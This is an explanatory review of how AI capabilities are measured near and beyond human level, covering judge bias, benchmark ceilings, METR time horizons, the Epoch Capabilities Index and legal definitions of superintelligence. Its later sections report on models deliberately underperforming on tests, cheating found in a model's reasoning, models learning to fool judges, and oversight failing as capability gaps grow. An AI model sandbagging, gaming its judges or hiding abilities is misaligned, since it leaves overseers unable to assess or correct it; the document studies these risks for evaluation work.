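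All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for each model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Riis objected to the same bias in Crafty, which he said rewarded players for playing like it. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so choosing a judge from a different company may help less as models improve.

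The bias isn't inevitable. In *MA-Bench*, no judge favoured its own family by more than 0.03 points, less than the uncertainty in any model's score. Its judges used a fixed list of points to give about 126 separate verdicts on each brief. Such a list, a little like an answer key, leaves less room for the judge's own opinion, which may be why there was less bias.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) finds that leading models often agree strongly when they mark debates, but that shared model families explain part of the agreement, so the models, like the followers of Goldman's guru, are not independent judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds that when judges disagree, testing on more questions won't remove the resulting error, because a bigger test doesn't show which judge to believe.

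The method of judging can matter more than the choice of judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had models from the previous half-year compare newer models' answers in pairs, then used the verdicts to predict how capable the newer models were. Replacing the judge typically changed the prediction error by 0.30, while switching between comparing pairs and marking each answer separately changed it by 0.78.

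### Why a weak judge saves so few labels

One remedy for a judge's bias is to measure it and subtract it. Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model is right. A judge can mark a million answers at almost no cost, and experts can label a few hundred of them. The company uses the experts' labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's overall mark. The corrected figure is unbiased, and the judge's marks make it more precise than an estimate from the experts' labels alone.

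Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, each expert label does the work of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many free verdicts there are. They proved that no unbiased method using a random sample can do better. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers. The judge can then save at most half of the labels.

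Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 answers right and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100. The judge makes as many mistakes as it is trying to find, and how much it can help depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's 100 errors | ρ² | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It finds every mistake but rejects 100 correct answers | 0.44 | 180 |
| It misses 50 mistakes and rejects 50 correct answers | 0.20 | about 125 |
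| It misses all 100 mistakes and accepts everything | none | 100 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct, and the company needs experts to find that out. Accepting every answer without reading it would be as accurate as the judge, at 90%.

If the judge makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates, the limit on the saving in expert labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones. The limit matters less for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that corrected model verdicts can be more precise than expert labels alone, especially when the judge is accurate and the model being judged is right about half the time.

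Without the correction, a weak judge can even rank models better than itself in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. If the judge marks by its own answers, it counts each model's extra correct answers as mistakes, so it gives A 90 and B 80.

Crafty's supporters assumed that the champions' errors were unrelated to the referee's. If so, even a weak referee ranks the champions correctly. Dorner and colleagues assume that the better models know everything the judge knows. Real models fall between these two assumptions. When Llama-3-70B, which scored 79% on a general knowledge test, graded the ten best models of July 2024, it got their order badly wrong but did not quite reverse it.

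### Experts as the standard

Researchers often test a weak judge against experts who could have done the work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), legal experts marked models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average the models scored below 40% for substance, and another model's marks for the same answers differed considerably from the experts'. In *EuroExec* (2026), human experts marked AI answers to business executives' decision tasks. The one AI judge tested showed biases that earlier research had described.

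In both cases the experts were probably the better judges, but a disagreement doesn't prove this, because experts might also reject an answer better than their own. *EuroExec* also acknowledges that a different group of experts would have produced different numbers. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled AI agents' actions, and 80 of the 360 labels needed adjudication.

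Researchers can measure a judge more reliably by planting faults in the work themselves, since they then know what they changed and rely less on opinion. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted faults in AI agents' research work and asked models to detect them. The best judge was 54.5% accurate on faults in the agents' tool use and 47.5% accurate on faults in their finished reports. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than the ones agents make on their own.

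### As the gap grows

Judges may become steadily less accurate as models become more capable than they are. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled chains of supervision in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, at which a weaker chess player would expect about 9% of the points, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 13.5% in the bluffing game Mafia and 10.0% when the overseer had to catch harmful code. The rates were lower still when the overseen systems were stronger.

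Other experiments don't fit a single curve, partly because a stronger model can also be more helpful. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, even though the gap in ability between judges and debaters was wider. In the 2026 training experiment, a weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the model answer its critic made up for the difference.

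*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that larger models judge more accurately, but a more capable judge can also make different errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the strongest judge became too strict when it was given the policy that the agents were supposed to follow, while a weaker judge given the same policy didn't change its verdicts.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) examined whether models learn to fool a judge because of the capability gap between them or because of the judge's own capability. Its main experiments used judges at least as strong as the models they judged, so they don't cover weaker judges, the case that matters most for superintelligence. One test with a smaller judge showed no effect of the gap, but other differences between the models made the result hard to interpret. Judges of the same size from different model families differed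 widely.

All the accuracy figures for judges depend on someone having the right answer, whether from a story, a set of tests or an expert. When no expert can mark an economic policy or a research plan, nobody can tell whether the judges were right until the results come in, which may take decades. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could still help, for instance by pointing out a hidden flaw in a proposed experiment for the judge to check. They have so far tested the idea only on code and puzzles.

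## How is AI measured once it passes the people who write the tests?

Elasky and colleagues used code and puzzles because they could check who was right with a program or a known solution. Most benchmarks rely on an answer key written by people, which works well while the systems know less than those people. As the systems catch up, their scores bunch together near the maximum, and mistakes in the key begin to determine which system ranks first.

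### Full marks and faulty keys

A ceiling effect occurs when a test can't separate systems because they all score near its maximum. Suppose system A gets 2% of a certain kind of question wrong and system B gets only 0.5% wrong. B makes a quarter as many mistakes, but on a test of 100 such questions it has about a 27% chance of tying with A or scoring lower. If both systems get full marks, the test can't show how either would do on harder questions.

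Adding harder questions involves a compromise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very good at separating systems near that level but poor at separating others. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range of ability, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

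A faulty answer key can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 official answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly loses those 50 marks and scores 95%. A second system answers the other 950 questions correctly but repeats 40 of the 50 official errors, so it scores 99%. Even if it missed 39 of the 950, it would still outscore the perfect system by 951 marks to 950. It might have picked up the errors from a textbook that the question writers used, or from a copy of the test in its training data.

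These errors do less harm when scores are well below the maximum. Fifty faulty answers can shift a score by at most five percentage points, so they can't reverse the order of two systems that are 20 points apart. Near the maximum, five points may be more than the gap between two systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its software tasks sometimes need fixing when METR runs them, and gives potentially broken tasks as one reason for not reporting what models can do with 99% reliability. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a flawless system would succeed only 98% of the time.

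Examiners can correct an answer key by rechecking the questions where the best systems disagree with it. This works if a mistake is easy to see once someone points it out, or if the answer can be checked another way. When Axiom's team found that the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem was wrong, Lean could confirm that their replacement was right. Without such a check, an examiner has to decide whether a system that disagrees with the key knows more or knows less than the people who wrote the key.

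### A cancer that no doctor can see

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that a test anchored to human answers can't measure ability far above the human level, even if the humans marked it as well as anyone could. He imagines someone in 1970 who measures the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. This would have worked for decades, but it would have started to fail by the late 1990s because the moves grandmasters approved of weren't always the ones that won.

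His medical example is an AI system that can see a cancer on a scan when no doctor can. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and doctors can see 80 of the tumours. If the doctors' verdicts are the answer key, a system that copies the doctors scores 100%. A system that finds all 100 tumours and makes no mistakes scores 98%, because the 20 tumours the doctors missed are scored as false alarms.

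Manheim accepts that later outcomes could settle this case. If the other 20 patients develop cancers that doctors can see a year later, the first system was right. Luck can't explain this, because 20 patients picked at random from the 920 the doctors had cleared would include, on average, fewer than one with cancer. But someone has to compare the old scans with the new diagnoses, and Manheim thinks that is unlikely to happen.

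Treatment recommendations are harder to test. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will probably refuse to give it, and nobody will find out what the drug would have done. A clinical trial could settle the question, but the people who approve trials would first need some reason to think the system might be right. Acting on an accurate warning can also remove the evidence that it was accurate. If doctors act on an early diagnosis and remove a tumour before it is visible on a scan, a later scan will look the same as if the diagnosis had been wrong.

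Manheim concludes that we won't know when systems become superhuman in most domains. His examples show that whether we can tell depends on the domain. Chess ability can be judged by game results and mathematical ability by proofs, and he considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than people. Even these measures can fail to capture ability above a certain level. The cars keep to the speed limit, so their accident record doesn't show whether they could stay safer than people at much higher speeds.

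Evaluators have tried several other standards of comparison.

| Measure | What it compares a system with | Leading result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | other AI systems | 174 |
| Time horizon | how long skilled people take over a task | up to 27 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | the work of a paid professional | 41.3% |
| Consistency checks | the system's own other answers | no single figure |

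### Comparing systems with each other

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares AI models with one another, much as Elo ratings compare chess engines. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its statistical model comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

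$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the benchmark results.

This makes it possible to compare models that no single test could separate well. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 120 and a new one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1.

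| | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 120 | 50% | 2% |
| Middle model | 140 | 88% | 12% |
| Recent model | 160 | 98% | 50% |

The old test separates the early model from the middle one, and the new test separates the middle model from the recent one. Together they show how far apart the early and recent models are, even though the recent model scores near the top of the old test and the early model scores near the bottom of the new one.

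The formula has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). No person appears in the calculation. Even a benchmark's difficulty depends on AI, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. We therefore can't tell from a score of 174 whether a model is more capable than a chemist, or than anyone else.

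A ten-point lead on the ECI is also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, because the size of the intervals on both scales depends on the statistician's assumptions. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21.

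The same formula shows the ceiling effect. A model with an ECI of 164 has an expected score of 98.0% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 174 scores only slightly higher, at 99.8%. WeirdML would still separate the two, at 82% and 91%. Epoch AI can keep measuring progress as long as people keep producing benchmarks that the best models fail. It gives a model an ECI only if at least four of the model's scores, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%. A system that scored above 90% on all 41 benchmarks would have no ECI.

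A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so neither model was better at everything. A model at the top of the index isn't necessarily above human level, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

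### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR measures the length of a task by how long people typically take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This does not include how long the model takes, which is usually much less.

To find the horizon, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt each task, and times them. It combines the times of those who succeed using the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that a model completes a task that takes people *t* hours, the original version of the curve is

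$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which is 2^(α/β). If α and β are both 1, a model has a 73% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for two hours, 27% for four hours and 12% for eight, so its horizon is two hours.

The leading models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They find horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

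A model with a 27-hour horizon may be more or less reliable than people at 27-hour tasks, because the 50% mark is a convention and skilled people often fail long tasks too. If 40% of professionals finished a 16-hour task and a model finished it 45% of the time, the model would be more reliable, even though its horizon might be below 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. This figure doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

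Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

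The horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the way METR treats human times, which changed the doubling time by no more than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to the newest models, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

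METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result, and METR found that models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that other forecasters extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are strong evidence against the extrapolations, but METR didn't measure the extrapolated horizons itself.

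### Why the hours are running out

METR's measurements became less precise as models approached the limit of what its tasks could measure. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, thought that colleagues might struggle to write software tasks hard enough to measure the next models.

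Part of the difficulty is the amount of human labour required. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Timing four people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would use 5,400 hours of skilled work, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine months. Fifty tasks of that length would take 32,000 hours, and there would be less and less time to do the work before the next model made the tasks too easy.

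In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so (METR, 2026). It has since relied more on what developers tell it. Its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff (METR, 2026). An evaluator that depends on such information has to trust the developer to be honest as well as competent.

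Some tasks have no maximum score, so evaluators can use them to measure a wider range of ability. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Apart from information from Anthropic, METR's main evidence was Mythos 5.2's performance in a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Evaluators can see which of two programs finishes sooner without knowing the best possible method.

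METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses the same kind of score to compare people working with different AI models. METR gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This measures how useful a model is to people, which may differ from how capable it is alone. If the person added nothing, the result would depend entirely on the model.

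### Competing with a paid professional

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI directly with people on 240 projects, most of them real jobs by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

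The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The index compares an agent with a specialist in each job, not with one person across every field, so its standard is closer to the harder of the two readings of "better than the specialists" in the invented benchmark. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects.

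The automation rate also has a ceiling, because an agent that slightly beats every freelancer and one that beats them all by a wide margin would both score 100%. Mazeika and colleagues publish Elo ratings too, which have no upper limit. These are based on direct comparisons between agents, with the human standard fixed at 1,000. If we count ties as wins, an automation rate of 2.5% corresponds to a rating about 640 points below the human standard, and a rate of 41.3% to one about 60 points below.

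The ratings still depend on whether the evaluators can recognise better work. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because nearly all the AI work in 2025 failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would have agreed 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement would now be much stronger evidence.

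Agreement also wouldn't show that the evaluators were right about work that was better than they could appreciate. Later results might show whether they were, but Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. That makes the index practical to run, but removes the jobs whose outcomes could eventually be used to check the evaluators' judgments.

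### Catching a system in a contradiction

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a system gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of failing. The true chances add up to 100%, so at least one forecast is off by ten points or more. Anyone could exploit the mistake by selling the system two tickets for 60p each, one that pays £1 if the bill passes and one that pays £1 if it fails. The seller would collect £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever happened.

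Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr checked AI models' answers for consistency on tasks where people can't supply reliable answers (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023). They found a chess engine that gave opposite valuations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to their criminal record.

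These checks work however capable the system is, because the evaluator only needs to understand the rule that connects the answers. But they can't show that the answers are right. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the test with the bill, and so would one whose forecasts were wrong but consistent with each other. A contradiction shows only that the system is less reliable than it could be. It isn't evidence of low ability, since a chess engine that values two equivalent positions differently may still beat everyone who could spot the inconsistency.

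Each contradiction that a consistency check finds shows that the system is not perfectly reliable, but a long run without one does not establish how good it is. Consistency checks can therefore set an upper limit on reliability, whereas Mahran's tests could establish only a minimum for what an examinee perceives.

### When a low score hides an ability

Evaluators also need to know whether a test result reflects a system's full ability. A model can fail because it lacked the right tools or reached its limit on computation, so METR first tries out the tools on a small set of tasks and later checks whether the model had enough computation to finish. A model could also fail deliberately. Suppose one system can solve 45% of a test's problems and submits all its correct answers, while another can solve 90% but discards half of its correct answers. Both would score 45%, so evaluators couldn't tell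 them apart by score.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that it probably wasn't. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the results weren't misleading.

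Hidden ability matters most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

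Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

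An argument that a model is safe mainly because its ability is limited needs good evidence of that limit. Test scores alone aren't enough, because a misaligned model might have a reason to score badly. Judged by their scores, the two systems that scored 45% would look equally safe, although the second was deceptive and more capable. An evaluator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as the trend from earlier models or signs in its reasoning that it failed deliberately.

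Even with much more access, METR and Anthropic could disagree about how capable the models were. For a second review, in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data about its use of AI in research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risks were low in July, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

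## Can a law or a contract use superintelligence as a threshold?

METR suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold, but nobody faced a penalty, because Anthropic had set the threshold itself. Under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, anyone who developed a superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, so a court would have to decide whether a system was a superintelligence.

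*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill by Sanders and Casar, its authors. A year earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* also defined artificial superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called for a ban in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. That month OpenAI and Microsoft revised a contract under which some of their rights and payments depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

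| Document | Reference group | Range of tasks | Margin | Who decides | If they can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | "significantly" | scientists and the public decide when to lift the ban | the ban stays |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "human", unspecified | most domains or tasks | none, since matching is enough | the Energy Secretary advises Congress | developers' duties stay the same |
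| Sanders-Casar bill | "human", unspecified | a broad range of domains or tasks | none, since matching is enough | a new federal department, and courts for penalties | no approval to deploy, but probably no conviction |
| OpenAI-Microsoft contract, October 2025 | "humans", unspecified | most economically valuable work | any lead | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft keeps its rights and payments |

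### Which human?

Sanders told the public that he wanted to ban "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill is much broader. Its sponsors summarise it as banning any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

In the invented benchmark, a novice solves 10 problems in each field and a specialist solves 40. If a court took "human" to mean an ordinary adult, a system that solved 10 in each field would be an illegal superintelligence. If it took "human" to mean a specialist, the system would need to solve 40, and more than 40 to be smarter than any human. DeepMind's researchers would call a system at the level of the median human AGI, so on the broadest reading the bill bans what they call AGI. A prosecutor might argue that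 Claude Fable 5.2 already qualifies, since it did at least as well as the paid professional on 41% of freelance projects.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, makes the bill sound narrower by describing the banned system as one that exceeds human ability, leaving out "match". Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it did pass, its wording would matter a great deal, because American courts can strike down a criminal law when ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

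The new department could solve this by publishing a list of tests, with advice from a board of experts. The legal threshold would then be a score on those tests, with all the limits that benchmarks have. If the board and the department disagreed, the department would presumably prevail, since the board only advises. Developers would need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), so a system would stay off the market if the department couldn't tell whether it was superintelligent. In a criminal trial, however, the same doubt would prevent a conviction, because the prosecution would have to prove that the system was superintelligent.

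Under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, an artificial superintelligence must match or exceed people across most domains, operate autonomously for long periods, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A machine that surpassed every human at everything but couldn't modify itself wouldn't count, although it would meet Good's definition. A self-modifying machine of average human ability could count, because the definition doesn't require it to exceed people.

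Little depends on the answer, however. The bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems, using classified tests and, where feasible, outside assessors. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would use the results to help Congress judge whether systems might become superintelligent, and would propose responses, including nationalisation, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Testers could disagree about that likelihood without changing anyone's legal duties, and the department could report both views. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that works on catastrophic AI risk, welcomes the bill partly because it would help the government keep up with a rapidly changing technology.

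### A ban that lasts until scientists agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether a planned system would reach that level. The ban could end only with "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". DDG's *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)* (2025), a law firm's commentary, therefore calls it a conditional ban.

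The condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build a superintelligence. If scientists disagree or don't know, the ban stays. This rule is workable under uncertainty, but it could block a safe system for as long as a large minority of scientists had doubts. The statement gives no figure for the scientific agreement or public support it requires. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with it, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. This result shows support for the ban, but not how much public support would be enough to lift it.

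One supporter, the actor Stephen Fry, said that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If that were true by definition, no research could show that a superintelligence was controllable, and the conditional ban would be permanent. Fry's conclusion doesn't follow from the statement's comparison with humans, and neither does Aguirre's claim that superintelligence is unpredictable by definition.

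A ban on development also has to apply before there is a system to test, when its developers may not know what it will be able to do. Regulators would have to judge the plan by the company's stated aims, the trend from earlier models, or the amount of computing power involved.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to make a contract depend on AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, but its rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract's text had come out in a court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

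When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI differently, as a system that would master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. It might do most office and warehouse jobs better than the present staff without being a world expert in anything, or it might master ten sciences and still be unable to do most paid work.

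In 2023 the companies added a financial test. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, which for Microsoft was then $92 billion. The board could rely on an estimate instead of actual earnings, but Microsoft had to approve the method. Profits are easier to count than intelligence, but they don't measure it, since an unremarkable product with enough customers could earn $92 billion and a superintelligence that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing.

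Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI. It stood to gain from saying it had, because it was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The payments would continue until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

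The announcement didn't name the panel's members or say what criteria, evidence or voting rule they would use. A divided panel would presumably have failed to verify AGI, which would have favoured Microsoft. The 2030 date at least meant that the research rights couldn't depend on the panel forever.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal dispute over what their bond covered. These bonds now tend to use easily observed triggers, such as wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy makers of experimental drugs often make part of the price depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

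Drug approval is closer to the panel, because it also depends on expert judgement. The two companies don't have to agree on whether the drug is good, only on whether the agency has approved it. Likewise, it can be clear that a panel has verified AGI even if nobody can say exactly what AGI is. The contract is therefore usable, but its threshold depends on who sits on the panel.

A drug agency can rely on clinical trials, and its reasons for approving a drug are unconnected with the merger. The AGI panel, by contrast, would have had to choose between the views of the companies paying for its answer. Reuters reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said "we built AGI", while Microsoft's Satya Nadella thought the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%. A panellist who accepted either man's standard would have largely decided who got the money.

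The clause no longer appears to be in force. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process for applying it hadn't changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. The payments therefore no longer depend on a judgement about intelligence. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that these changes ended the clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, more cautiously calls the quoted phrase an "apparent reference" to it. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so part of the clause could still apply to them.

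### Counting operations and naming abilities

Hawley and Blumenthal's binding rules also don't require anyone to judge a system's intelligence. They apply to every system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a system must join the testing programme before deploying it, or pay at least $1 million a day. Anyone with the company's records can work out whether a system qualifies. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second would reach the threshold after about 145 days. A regulator can also do this calculation for a planned system, before training starts.

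But the computing power used to train a system doesn't directly measure what it can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years by one trained with an eighth of that, which the rule would not cover. Someone might also get more out of a small model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies together, neither of which adds to its training computation. The rule would also cover an enormous model that had learned very little. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it.

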